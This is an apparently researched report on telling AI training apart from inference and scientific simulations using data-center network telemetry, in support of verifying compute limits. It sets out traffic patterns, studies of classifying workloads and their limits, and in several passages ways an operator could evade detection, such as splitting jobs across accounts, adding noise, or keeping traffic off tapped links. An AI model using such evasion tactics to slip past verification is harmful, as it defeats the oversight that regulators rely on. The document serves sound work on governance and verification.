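# Telling AI training, inference and scientific computing apart from data-center network traffic

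## What network telemetry records and what a verifier needs to decide

Companies train and run large AI models in data centers, buildings that hold thousands of specialized chips (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) joined by fast networks. A large model does not fit on one chip, so the chips divide the work and keep exchanging intermediate results. Network telemetry records which machine sent data to which other machine, how much it sent, and when. Data-center operators already collect it to find faults, tune performance and bill customers. Researchers in AI governance want to know whether an outsider could use the same records to tell what kind of computation the chips are doing.

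Verifiers need to identify the kind of computation because some proposed rules would limit one kind and leave the rest alone. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites a 2025 proposal for an international agreement that would monitor, restrict or prohibit training above certain amounts of computation. The agreement would allow inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. The same chips can do either, so an operator (the party running the data center) could declare inference and train a model instead. The verifier (the party checking compliance) would have to detect this.

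The verifier must classify each job on the chips as one of four kinds: a large training run, which the agreement limits; model serving, meaning inference for users; a scientific simulation of, say, the climate or a protein; or a small permitted job, such as a training run well below the threshold. Small and large training runs produce the same kinds of transfers, so the verifier also needs the cluster extent, the number and location of the chips taking part. To get that, it has to find the job boundary, the line between chips that belong to one computation and chips that do not. Even after the verifier finds this boundary, several small jobs may be parts of one large job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a single actor may be behind many apparently separate customers and may split a workload among them, in parallel or in sequence.

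### The networks of an AI data center

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by nacicankaya last updated in April 2026, describes the three networks that an AI data center usually has. The compute network links the chips and carries the numbers they exchange during a calculation. The storage network brings in training data and model weights and takes away checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. An ordinary Ethernet network handles users' requests, the responses, and administration.

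Engineers call internal traffic, between machines in the building, "east-west" and external traffic, which enters or leaves the building, "north-south". Sources classify storage traffic differently. nacicankaya counts it as east-west, while *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, counts it as north-south. A verifier needs to know whether data enters or leaves the building, so for this purpose storage traffic is internal unless the storage is elsewhere.

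Some operators keep the networks physically separate. The research clusters in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) have an Ethernet "front end" for scheduling and storage and a separate "back end" of InfiniBand, a specialized low-latency network, on which chips exchange training results. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, assigns inference to the front end and training to the back end. A busy back end is not enough to identify training, however, because serving a large model also takes several chips, which communicate over the back end. Some data centers also lack the physical separation, and their storage and ordinary Ethernet traffic share switches.

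External traffic is tiny by comparison. nacicankaya estimates that 256 GPUs serving a language model at full capacity produce about 385,000 tokens (word fragments) per second. Each token is sent out in a wrapper of roughly 250 bytes, so the total is 96 megabytes, or 0.77 gigabits, per second. The network card of a single modern GPU can handle 400 gigabits per second. A verifier could therefore feasibly record all traffic entering or leaving the data center. A stream of short answers to outside users would suggest inference, but an operator that runs a model for its own purposes, such as generating training data, might send almost nothing out.

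### Three kinds of record

For each of its ports, a switch keeps counters, which are running totals of bytes in, bytes out, packets and errors. Subtracting one reading from a later one gives the volume of traffic in the interval between them. The counters do not record the bytes' final destination or how the traffic was distributed within the interval.

A flow record logs one transfer's sender, receiver, start time, duration and size in bytes, but not its content. From many flow records, a verifier can build a flow matrix, a table of the bytes each machine or chip sent to every other during some time window. A packet capture copies the packets themselves, each with a precise time stamp, its headers and its content, though encryption may make the content unreadable. Full capture of one link running at 400 gigabits per second would fill 50 gigabytes of storage every second, and nacicankaya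 considers only random sampling practical on the compute network.

Cloud providers already collect some of this data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that they track bandwidth use between machines to keep their service healthy, and that they meter data entering and leaving a cluster, sometimes for billing. It also notes that customers could restructure their jobs to make these measurements misleading, though this would probably slow the jobs down.

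For all three kinds of record, a device can log only what passes through it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that switches and network cards receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, so seeing the whole cluster requires combining many partial records. Chips in one server exchange data over dedicated links such as NVIDIA's NVLink, and that data never reaches a network switch.

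| Observation point | What passes it | What never reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| External links of the building | Users' requests and answers, administration | Every transfer between machines inside |
| Storage network | Training data, model weights, checkpoints | Results that chips pass to each other during a calculation |
| Links between large groups of racks | Exchanges of jobs that span several groups | Jobs that fit within one group |
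| Switches just above the servers | Exchanges between servers | Exchanges within a server, or within a rack whose chips have their own internal links |

More traffic now falls in the last column. NVIDIA's NVL72 system connects 72 chips in a rack with copper cable. A passive splitter can copy the light in an optical fiber, but a copper tap needs active electronics and, in practice, the vendor's help. Google's TPU pods, groups of its own AI chips with fast links among themselves, can exceed 9,000 chips. If only the links between pods are tapped, nacicankaya writes, an entire frontier training run could finish without sending any traffic over a tapped link.

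Traffic between servers is easier to inspect than traffic on the links inside a server, which is hard to inspect without special hardware. Modern clusters use remote direct memory access, in which one machine's network card writes directly into another machine's memory and largely bypasses the processor. A common version wraps the data in ordinary internet packets, which standard inspection tools can often capture, according to Avesani and colleagues.

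### One training step as a series of transfers

Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the software works back through the layers and computes gradients, which give the direction and amount by which each model parameter should change. It then updates the parameters. The data sent over the network in each cycle depends on how engineers divide the work, which they do in four main ways. Avesani and colleagues give traffic sizes for each, using a small model with 128 million parameters in 12 layers, spread over eight GPUs, with two bytes per number.

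In data parallelism, every chip holds a complete copy of the model and works on different text. The copies must stay identical, so the chips combine their gradients before each update. The gradients take up 256 megabytes because there is one value per parameter, and the chips exchange them once per step.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few consecutive layers. When a chip finishes its layers, it sends the intermediate values, called activations, to the next chip. Each transfer is about 50 megabytes in the example, and the same amount returns on the backward pass. Only neighboring chips in the pipeline exchange data.

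Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer across chips. The chips must then merge partial results twice per layer on the forward pass and twice on the backward pass, again about 50 megabytes each time. In the example, they must merge results every 1.5 milliseconds on the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds on the backward pass. Few networks can keep up, so engineers normally confine tensor parallelism to the chips of one server.

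Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. In these models, some layers consist of many alternative sub-networks ("experts"), and a router picks one or a few of them for each token. Each token travels to the chip or chips holding its experts and back, so every chip may send data to every other. With the same batch and an even spread of tokens, each of the eight chips sends about 44 megabytes per exchange, with four exchanges per layer in a step.

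Large runs combine these methods. Merging gradients or partial results across a whole group of chips is an example of a collective operation, a transfer in which the whole group takes part, and this particular one has the name all-reduce: every chip contributes an array of numbers and every chip ends up with the sum. The crude way is for each chip to send its full array to all the others. The usual way for large arrays is a ring. The N chips form a circle and cut their arrays of size M into N equal chunks. In each round every chip passes one chunk to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers to it. After N − 1 rounds each chip holds one fully summed chunk, and another N − 1 rounds pass the finished chunks around. Each chip has then sent 2(N − 1) chunks of size M/N:

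**bytes sent per chip = 2(N − 1)/N × M**

For eight chips and 256 megabytes, this gives 2 × 7/8 × 256 = 448 megabytes per chip, against 1,792 by the crude method. Two chips would need 256 megabytes each, and a thousand would need about 511 each, so the amount per chip hardly changes beyond a handful of chips. A counter on one chip's port can therefore give a rough indication of the model's size, but almost no indication of whether eight chips or eight thousand are training it. Even the size is uncertain, because the traffic also depends on how the model is divided. When engineers also divide it by layers, each chip synchronizes only a slice of it. A popular memory-saving method that spreads the parameters themselves across the chips raises the volume to about one and a half times that of plain data parallelism.

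Avesani and colleagues also measured the cycle on a modest real cluster of seven servers with one GPU each and 10-gigabit links, using the standard capture program tcpdump to record the traffic. A step took 1,390 milliseconds, including 340 milliseconds of gradient exchange. They caution against applying the absolute numbers to modern clusters.

### One inference request as a series of transfers

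A request arrives over the external network as a short text. In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes the whole text at once and stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, to avoid processing the text again. In the second stage, called decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, using the cache at every step. Neither stage involves a backward pass or computes gradients.

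The chips still have to exchange data during inference. Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference*, profiled Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters on servers with four H100 GPUs each. Under tensor parallelism, a model with L layers performs 2L + 1 all-reduces for each pass through it. With a 128-token prompt and a 128-token answer, their 32-layer, 8-billion-parameter model therefore performs 65 all-reduces for the prompt and 65 for each of the 127 further tokens, or 8,320 in total. Each message holds about a megabyte during prefill, when the model processes the prompt, and about 8 kilobytes during decode, when it generates the further tokens. On four chips, the all-reduce part of their volume formula gives about 204 megabytes for the request. If the four chips form a pipeline instead, the total falls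 to about 13 megabytes.

For comparison, the gradient of the same model, at two bytes per parameter, would occupy 16 gigabytes. So training moves data in very large transfers at long intervals, while serving one user moves it in thousands of small pieces. The difference would be less clear in a commercial service, because Xu and colleagues sent one request at a time and a service processes many together, which enlarges every message. The four-chip tensor-parallel exchange can also stay inside one server, where no switch would record it. In some services, separate machines handle prefill and decode, so the KV cache does cross the network, and these transfers can be large.

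### Volume, burst timing, flow matrix and topology use

Volume is the simplest of the four kinds of evidence that traffic records offer. *MonkeyTree* (2026), which is about placing several training jobs on one cluster, compares the types of traffic that training sends into the data-center network. Data-parallel exchange outweighs pipeline traffic by 7.5 times for a Llama model and 29.4 times for a GPT model, so a verifier at the switches would mostly see gradients.

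Burst timing depends on how computation alternates with data exchange. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), which covers the company's Ethernet equipment for training clusters, describes the traffic as highly bursty and structured. At 800 gigabits per second and above per GPU, a transfer of a few to tens of megabytes takes about 100 microseconds. A switch counter read once a second would average traffic across ten thousand such intervals. Its readings could still show that a port was busy, and perhaps a slow cycle of several seconds, but not individual bursts.

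The flow matrix records how much data each chip sends to every other chip. Eight chips have 56 possible sender-receiver pairs. A ring all-reduce sends 448 megabytes between each of eight pairs, while an evenly spread expert-parallel exchange sends about 6 megabytes between each of the 56. In *Rail-only*, Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues (2023) calculated the matrix for GPT models of up to a trillion parameters on as many as 3,072 GPUs and found that over 99% of GPU pairs exchange no data. *ChipLight* (2026), a chip-design study, also finds that training traffic is sparse and regular, with each device communicating with a few neighbors in its ring.

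Topology use means which parts of the network the bytes travel through. Cluster switches are arranged in tiers, and the "spine" switches at the top connect the groups below. Wang and colleagues calculate that tensor-parallel exchange makes up over 75% of all bytes and stays inside the servers. For the trillion-parameter model, pairs of GPUs in the same server exchange about 300 gigabytes per step, while pairs in different servers exchange about 6. The traffic between servers travels only between GPUs that hold the same position in their servers. Those GPUs share switches, so none of this traffic needs the spine. Heavy traffic through the spine would then be evidence against training of this kind.

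These patterns are computed, and they assume a conventional model that engineers have divided and placed in the best possible way. The same researchers also analyzed a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts on 16 servers. If tokens spread evenly in that model, the matrix is no longer sparse, because every GPU sends to every other and much of the traffic crosses between groups. A rule that treats a sparse matrix as a sign of training would miss such a run. It might also mistake scientific computing for training, since many scientific codes exchange data with a few fixed neighbors.

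### Counting a classifier's mistakes

A classifier is a procedure, usually a statistical model fitted to labeled examples, that turns such evidence into a verdict. Suppose that a verifier tests one on 120 jobs whose nature it knows, 20 of them violations:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating jobs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Permitted jobs | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of violating jobs that the classifier flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted jobs that it wrongly flags, here 6 of 100, or 6%. Precision is the share of flagged jobs that are real violations, here 18 of 24, or 75%. Many papers report F1, which combines precision and detection rate into one number and equals 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate), or about 82% here.

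Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would be 93%. It is a poor guide because a classifier that never flagged anything would still score 83% on these jobs. Precision also depends on the mix of jobs. One job in six in the table is a violation, and if violations were rarer, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a lower precision.

### Where the governance proposal came from

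In 2024, Heim and colleagues gave the proposal to classify workloads for regulators much of its present form. They argued that cloud providers could act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, as banks do in policing money laundering. Providers would keep records, verify customers' identities, estimate how much computation each customer used, and classify large jobs by type, a task the paper called workload classification. They would first rule out most customers, who never rent enough chips for long enough to train a frontier model. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at fairly constant utilization, show communication patterns that match the known forms of parallelism, and exchange little traffic with outside networks. The provider could check the remaining customers' jobs for these features, compare the results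 with what each customer had declared, and follow up when the two disagreed.

There is some reason to think this sort of data can distinguish workloads. Six commercial providers said in interviews that it was often already used to understand customers' workloads, and a classifier trained on records from individual machines in an academic cluster distinguished AI jobs of ten model types with 95% accuracy. That result probably would not carry over unchanged to commercial providers, because the researchers behind such classifiers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few hardware configurations and with more uniform software and data than real customers use. Even a 5% error rate might be too high, given the possible consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

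In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) turned the proposal into a research question, asking whether computing jobs can be reliably classified as training, inference or unrelated to AI. They described two difficulties. The first is that the method must work from the high-level data that providers already hold, without looking into customers' code, and must keep working as chips, software and algorithms change. The second is that customers who want to avoid classification can add noise to the way a job uses its hardware or split the job across accounts, providers and clusters.

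## Recognizing scientific codes from message patterns at Berkeley Lab

Supercomputer centers faced a version of the verifier's problem well before anyone proposed limits on AI training. They grant computing time for a stated purpose, but a program's name is poor evidence of what it does, because users can rename files. To detect misuse such as password cracking, Whalen, Peisert and Bishop (2012), in *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations*, tried to identify programs from the messages their processes exchange, using logs from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. All the programs they tested were scientific codes (simulation programs), so the test measured how well simulations can be told apart from each other, not how well they can be told apart from AI.

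### Why simulations leave distinctive flow matrices

A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells and updates them all in short time steps. Updating a cell requires the current values of the cells around it. When the model runs on many chips, each chip handles one patch of cells and, at every step, exchanges border values with the chips handling neighboring patches. Engineers call this a halo exchange. In the flow matrix, each chip sends data to the same few others at every step.

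In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) ran the climate model ICON in this way on 20,480 GPUs of the German supercomputer JUPITER. The cells were 1.25 km wide and each step covered 10 seconds of simulated time. The model simulated 145.7 days per real day, so one step took about 69 milliseconds. Its atmosphere has 336 million columns of cells, or about 16,400 per GPU. By a rough calculation, a square patch of that size has about 512 columns around its perimeter. With 90 levels per column and eight bytes per number, a GPU would send less than 0.4 megabytes for each physical quantity.

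ICON's ocean differs because its surface equations link every part of the ocean at once. The solver spends most of its time on global communication, with very little calculation in between. Klocke and colleagues ran the ocean on the CPUs beside the GPUs. The ocean exchanges energy, water and carbon with the atmosphere every 10 simulated minutes, or about every four seconds of real time. One climate job therefore produces neighbor traffic, small global exchanges, and a slower cycle of exchanges between ocean and atmosphere.

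Molecular dynamics programs follow atoms instead of cells. Each chip owns a region of space, sends the coordinates of atoms near its boundary to adjacent regions, and gets back the forces on them. In the widely used program GROMACS, data for a diagonal neighbor travels through intermediate chips, one dimension at a time, so each chip has fewer direct partners. Doijade, Alekseenko and colleagues (2025), in *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange*, report steps of 100 to 200 microseconds at peak speed.

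Electric forces reach much further than the next region. To compute them, the program spreads the charges over a three-dimensional grid and applies a Fourier transform along each dimension in turn. Each chip needs complete lines of the grid, so the chips redistribute the grid between dimensions, with each sending data to many others. GROMACS can reserve some chips for the transforms. The flow matrix then has a sparse part and a dense part, with traffic between them. Doijade and colleagues left the transforms out of their benchmarks, which ran on up to 1,152 GPUs, so their timings cover only the neighbor exchange.

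Many molecular simulations would never be visible at a network switch because they fit in one server. Studies of biological molecules commonly involve tens to hundreds of thousands of atoms, and adding GPUs stops making GROMACS faster at around 20,000 atoms per GPU. A simulation of 100,000 atoms would therefore gain little speed from more than five GPUs, and one server can hold eight.

Even among grid-based codes, the number of partners varies a lot. Nansamba, Namugwanya and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Caliper and Benchpark to Analyze MPI Communication Patterns*, measured three simulation benchmarks on a CPU system and two of them also on a system with AMD GPUs. In Kripke, which models particles passing through matter, a process had three partners at a corner of the domain and six in the middle. AMG2023 solves equations on a series of increasingly coarse grids. A process had over 100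 partners on the coarse grids, but most of the data moved between near neighbors on the fine ones.

### Computational dwarfs

A computational dwarf is a pattern of calculation and communication that many programs share, whatever their subject or programming language. The first list had seven, hence the name:

- structured grids, such as the regular cells of many climate models;
- unstructured grids, whose cells are irregular;
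- n-body methods, which compute forces between particles;
- spectral methods, which rely on Fourier transforms;
- dense linear algebra, on tables full of numbers;
- sparse linear algebra, on tables that are mostly zeros;
- Monte Carlo methods, which repeat random trials and hardly communicate.

Later researchers added six more dwarfs to cover computing outside science, including graph traversal and dynamic programming. A program can belong to several dwarfs, as GROMACS does by combining particle calculations with transforms. The idea is attractive for a verifier because a new simulation program would still resemble its dwarf, so the verifier would not need a sample of every program.

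### The test on 1,681 logs

Scientific codes usually communicate through the Message Passing Interface (MPI), a standard set of commands for sending data between processes. At Berkeley, a monitoring library intercepted and logged these commands. Whalen, Peisert and Bishop had 1,681 logs from 29 codes, which ran on up to many thousands of processes. Each row of a log gives the sender, the receiver, the command, the number of bytes, and how many times the program issued the command. In their paper's example, a process issues the same command 26 times, each time sending 599,136 bytes to process 1.

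The logs filled hundreds of gigabytes, too much for the software, and some codes had far more logs than others, so the researchers drew a 5% sample that weighted every code equally. They compared three classifiers. Naive Bayes treats the features as unrelated once the code is known. Tree-augmented naive Bayes allows for the strongest links between features, for instance that a certain command tends to carry small messages. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. The classifiers' average F1 scores were 80.7%, 88.1% and 88.3% respectively, so the links between features evidently matter.

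| Code | Field | Main dwarf | Naive Bayes | Tree-augmented | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fvcam | Atmosphere | Structured grids | 0.872 | 0.923 | 0.957 |
| namd | Molecular dynamics | n-body | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| pmemd | Molecular dynamics | n-body | 0.721 | 0.801 | 0.773 |
| paratec | Materials science | Spectral | 0.620 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| vasp | Materials science | Spectral | 0.702 | 0.760 | 0.783 |
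| pdgemm | Linear algebra | Dense linear algebra | 0.906 | 0.945 | 0.963 |

The good result for the atmospheric code comes only from runs with 64 processes. Results for the two molecular codes differ widely. The paper also gives identical sets of three scores for namd and cactus, an astrophysics code, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

Whalen, Peisert and Bishop report that most errors fell between codes of the same dwarf, or between codes that use the same software library. This is to be expected, because two codes with the same algorithm need the same data from the same neighbors, and two codes that call the same library for their Fourier transforms use identical software to produce that part of their traffic. But the researchers left out the full table of errors, and their one worked example only partly supports the claim. The hardest code to recognize, paratec, had a recall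 of 63.1%. About 11% of its misses were misidentified as vasp, which does similar calculations, and another 11% as linear algebra in two other programs. Correcting all of these would raise its recall only to about 71%. The researchers expected much better scores from sorting codes by dwarf, but they did not run that test.

### What the scores carry over to

The logs came from inside the programs, so they differ from what a network tap would record. A tap would not capture the names of MPI commands. A broadcast appears in the log as one call, with a placeholder for the receiver, but crosses the network as many separate transfers. Messages between processes on the same machine appear in the log but never reach a switch. Flow records do include times, which the logs lacked.

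Peisert (2010), in *Fingerprinting Communication and Computation on HPC Machines*, used library logs because monitoring a supercomputer's network in real time was very hard or impossible without slowing it, and the center already collected the logs to study performance. A verifier could not rely on such logs as easily, because the operator controls the software that writes them. Peisert warns that a user could make one code imitate another's messages, though this would probably slow the code considerably.

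A second difficulty is that the classifiers assigned a code to each row of a log rather than to whole jobs. The software divided the rows into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. The published procedure has no step to keep the rows of one run together, so rows from the same run could land in both the training and the test data. A run on 64 processes can contribute many near-identical rows, so a classifier can score well by recognizing a run it has already seen. The balancing step probably made this worse, since giving a rare code equal weight means copying its rows.

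That pushes the score up, but working from single rows pushes it down, because a verifier could pool the thousands of rows it would have for each job. The detection rate for jobs could therefore be higher or lower than 88.3%.

Peisert's smaller study did keep training and test runs separate. It trained four methods on ten runs, nine of them on 64 nodes, and all the test runs used 256 nodes. The methods mostly failed when they used one set of features per processor. All four scored 0% on Cactus, and many codes were mislabeled as MHD2D, a plasma code. MHD2D was the only training run on 256 nodes, and one of the features was the processor's number, so the classifiers had probably learned the size of the run instead of its content. Peisert then used one set of features for each whole run, mostly averages and ratios, such as the share of other nodes that a node contacts. With these features, two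 of the four methods identified eight of nine test runs, not counting a code that was absent from the training data. The sample is tiny (three of the nine were runs of one code), but it shows that features that grow with the size of a job can make a classifier fail. A verifier who trains a classifier on small clusters and uses it to inspect large ones should expect the same problem.

In a companion study, *Network-Theoretic Classification of Parallel Computation Patterns*, Whalen, Engle and colleagues (2012) took 328 logs of whole runs and tested whether each pair came from the same program. Their best method compared how often each process used each MPI command. It matched 92.3% of the pairs that belonged together and wrongly matched 0.5% of the others. At that error rate, comparing a new run with 300 runs of other programs would still produce one or two false matches.

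That method needs command names. The method closest to what a flow matrix would allow used no names and counted small patterns of who sends to whom among groups of four processes. It found 77.6% of the true pairs, with 2.2% false matches, and took days to compute. Requiring an exact match between communication graphs found only 26.6%, because a program's pattern can change with its input, as namd's does with the molecule it simulates. Many programs also have a phase in which every process contacts every other, and during that phase a table of partners does not help tell them apart. None of these methods used byte counts, which a flow matrix includes, so the figures may understate what a verifier could do.

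### Later work on recognizing supercomputer applications

Later researchers mostly moved from analyzing messages to measuring the machine, including its power use in *Catch Me If You Can* (2020). In *An Execution Fingerprint Dictionary for HPC Application Recognition*, Jakobsche, Lachiche and colleagues (2021) stored the average of a single measurement from the second minute of each run in a dictionary, then looked up new runs in it. The data came from repeated runs of eleven benchmark programs on 4 or 32 machines. The best measurements were of memory and reached an F1 of 1.0, but some network card counters reached 0.95 to 0.96 alone, which is encouraging for a verifier that has only traffic totals. However, these scores depend mostly on having the same program and input in both training and test. Recognition was weaker when the researchers left an input size or a whole program out of training.

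In *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024) compared program files instead of program behavior, because new inputs and system noise change how a program uses the machine. Their classifier reached an average F1 of 90% over 92 classes of application, in a test that included programs absent from its training data. A verifier could use this method only with access to the operator's software, and network records are supposed to make that access unnecessary.

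None of the Berkeley tests included AI training as a class. *NVBleed* (2025), a security study, included both scientific computing and AI training in one experiment. It recorded traffic on the links between GPUs inside a single machine while the machine ran one of eight molecular dynamics benchmarks or trained one of ten neural networks. Using both link counters and timing, the best classifier reached F1 scores between 85% and 98%, depending on the machine and on whether the job used two, four or eight GPUs. The GPUs were several generations old, and the neural networks were small image models and similar designs, all trained on images of handwritten digits. The scores cover all 18 programs at once, so mistaking one molecular benchmark for another counts as an error just like mistaking it for training. They therefore don't reveal how often the classifier confused molecular dynamics with training,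 which is the rate that matters to a verifier.

A better test could use the recordings of scientific and AI jobs that Shen, Bonato and colleagues (2025) published in one common format in *ATLAHS*. Their software turns a library log into something close to flow records by breaking collective operations into individual sends and receives and removing transfers between GPUs in the same server.

### What should separate simulation from AI training

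Engineers who design communication software distinguish scientific computing traffic from machine learning traffic. *GPU-centric Communication Schemes for HPC and ML Applications* (2025) roughly associates nearest-neighbor traffic with simulation and collective operations with distributed machine learning. *Tools-CC-Bench* (2026) also finds markedly different patterns, but notes that scientific codes use all-reduce too. The presence of a collective operation is therefore weak evidence of machine learning, but its size should be a much better indicator. A solver's all-reduce often carries a few numbers, while the gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model fill 16 gigabytes.

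The number of bytes each pair of chips exchanges per step is probably the best single feature for recognizing scientific codes. In measurements by Nansamba and colleagues on 64 GPU processes, the average message was about 87 kilobytes for Kripke and 1.3 kilobytes for AMG2023. Border traffic grows with the surface of each chip's patch, while gradient traffic grows with the number of parameters. A verifier should add up the bytes between two chips over a whole burst, because communication software splits large transfers into chunks and a single chunk may look small.

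The direction of traffic can also help, because neighbors in a simulation send to each other, whereas a simple ring all-reduce moves data only one way. Step length is another clue. A step takes 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds in fast molecular dynamics and 69 milliseconds in ICON, but more than a second even in the small seven-GPU training cluster described earlier. Switch counters read once a second are too slow to show these simulation steps, so ICON's four-second ocean cycle could be mistaken for a training step.

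Some other obvious features do little to distinguish scientific computing from AI training. ICON used as many chips as a frontier training run of 2024. Its saved state is about 16,000 gibibytes, so its writes to storage would resemble training checkpoints. Both kinds of work also use sparse matrices.

The simulations most likely to be mistaken for training are those that move a lot of data among many chips. Fourier transforms, used in materials science and large molecular simulations, re-sort data in a way that resembles expert parallelism. Distributed matrix multiplication (pdgemm) is close to tensor parallelism. AI training is not one of the thirteen dwarfs, but its arithmetic is mostly dense linear algebra, so the confusion would arise in that class if the Berkeley errors are a guide. A classifier would also need more than a single "training" class to learn from. *Collective Communication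 Profiling of Modern-day Machine Learning Workloads* (2025) found that traffic differs between types of model, such as language and vision models, but is similar within a type.

AI weather models learn to forecast from past weather, so producing one is AI training, but engineers split the map data across GPUs as they would for a simulation. In *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026), a single example at 3-kilometer resolution needs more memory than a typical 80-gigabyte GPU has. Groups of GPUs therefore share one map and exchange data along the borders between their sections during the forward and backward passes. The groups then combine their gradients as in ordinary data parallelism. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) divides its GPUs by longitude, latitude and batch. *Jigsaw* (2025) combines a split map with tensor parallelism on up to 256 GPUs.

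These jobs are training, and a classifier that looks for gradient sums would label them correctly, but one that looks for neighbor exchange would label them simulations. At 256 GPUs, the job is small compared with a frontier run, and an agreement would probably permit it. The trained thunderstorm model can also make forecasts with its map split across GPUs. The GPUs then exchange no gradients, and the remaining border traffic would be hard to tell from that of a conventional weather simulation.

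## The Cambridge packet-capture testbed and the problem of labeled data

Researchers can measure a classifier's detection and false-alarm rates only on traffic whose source they already know, and almost no such traffic from data centers is public. Popeanga (2025) addressed this in a Cambridge master's dissertation, *Application identification in data centres*, by building a small network, running known programs on it and recording their packets.

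### Why labeled traffic is scarce

Companies rarely release recordings of their internal traffic because the recordings could help competitors and contain users' data, which privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR protect. Anonymizing the recordings is difficult and can make them less useful. Facebook, Google and Alibaba have published records of how some of their clusters use resources, but no packets. The public packet collections that researchers use to test traffic classifiers mostly cover phone apps, web browsing, household devices and malware. Popeanga points out that data-center researchers once relied on measurements from Microsoft that turned out not to match Facebook's traffic. A verifier with labeled data from only one operator could make the same mistake of generalizing from it.

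Capturing packets on fast links is also difficult. At 10 gigabits per second, a 64-byte packet passes in 51.2 nanoseconds, but ordinary capture software records times only to about a microsecond, so roughly twenty such packets could share one timestamp. Specialized cards record times precisely enough, but then storage becomes the limit. A 10-gigabit link carries up to 20 gigabits per second across both directions, and the best disks in Popeanga's capture machines could write about 3. On a 400-gigabit link, the same packet would pass in 1.3 nanoseconds, and those disks could save less than 1% of the traffic in one direction.

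### How the testbed works

The testbed is a rack of identical 12-core servers, each with a 10-gigabit fiber link to the same switch. Popeanga ran three services from DCPerf, a set of benchmarks that Meta uses to test hardware. TaoBench keeps data in memory and answers requests for it. DjangoBench is a web application modeled on Instagram. FeedSim imitates the ranking of items for a social media feed. Meta designed these benchmarks for much larger machines, so Popeanga reduced their settings.

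A control program automates each run. It reads a configuration file that gives each machine a role, such as client, server or database. It then starts the recording, starts the components in order, and stops the recording when a phase of the benchmark ends.

A device between the servers and their switch copies the signal on each fiber, adding a delay of about 5 nanoseconds. The copies go to capture cards in separate machines, so recording does not slow the services down. The cards time-stamp each packet in hardware, and a GPS-derived signal synchronizes their clocks. The saved files store these times to the nanosecond.

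Other programs then sort the packets into flows and compute 203 features for each. Packets belong to the same flow if they share a protocol, a pair of addresses and a pair of port numbers. The features include packet sizes, gaps between packets, duration, bytes sent each way, and retransmissions. Most come in three versions, one for each direction and one for both together.

The testbed stores each recording with the settings of the run, the service's performance, and a description of the system down to its installed packages. A researcher can use any of these as the label without recording the traffic again. A verifier could do the same for AI jobs, labeling one set of recordings first by type of job and later by model size or number of chips.

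### Why the perfect score was easy to get

| Service | Runs | Flows | How long a connection lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DjangoBench (client traffic) | 16 | 9,822,388 | One web request |
| TaoBench | 12 | 7,201 | A whole phase of the benchmark |
| FeedSim | 57 | 2,187 | The whole benchmark |

Popeanga kept a random sample of 83,628 DjangoBench flows, which still made up 90% of the data. Popeanga then trained three classifiers on 80% of all flows and tested them on the rest. All three reached 100% accuracy, including logistic regression, one of the simplest methods. A neural network given the first 800 bytes of each flow instead of the features scored at least 99.9%.

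A single feature was almost enough to tell the three services apart. The median gap between packets completely separated FeedSim from the other two. So did the lower quartile of packet sizes, on which TaoBench and DjangoBench overlapped only slightly. The number of bytes the client sent and the flow's duration were also strong features, but duration depends partly on how the benchmark handles connections. DjangoBench's load generator opens a new connection for every request, and the difference in duration would have been smaller if it had reused connections. Popeanga doubts that the task needed machine learning and suggests comparing two web servers built with different software as a harder test.

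Training and serving a language model are probably much more alike than these three services are, because both can run the same model on the same chips and exchange data through the same communication library. Much of the feature set would also have to change, because all three services use TCP, the internet's standard protocol for reliable connections, while AI chips mostly exchange data by remote direct memory access. Bytes and duration appear in ordinary flow records, so telling these services apart probably doesn't require packet capture, which is mildly encouraging for a verifier.

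Popeanga also tried to distinguish FeedSim runs at 5, 8 and 10 queries per second. The best feature-based classifier reached 83% accuracy, and its most informative features concerned timing and bursts. The neural network reached 95% from the first 800 bytes after the handshake, the exchange that opens a connection. That accuracy is hard to explain, because those bytes come before most of the queries and FeedSim's clients send random data. Without packet headers, the network's accuracy fell to 85%. Headers contain addresses, port numbers and time stamps that could identify a run, and because each run had only one query rate, identifying the run would reveal the rate. Each run had about 38 flows, and Popeanga describes no step that keeps a run's flows together when dividing the data. The network may therefore have learned partly to recognize runs. The method also seems fragile, because including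 the handshake reduced accuracy to 33%, no better than guessing among three rates. A handshake takes up only about a quarter of the 800 bytes.

### The MIT Supercloud and its 95%

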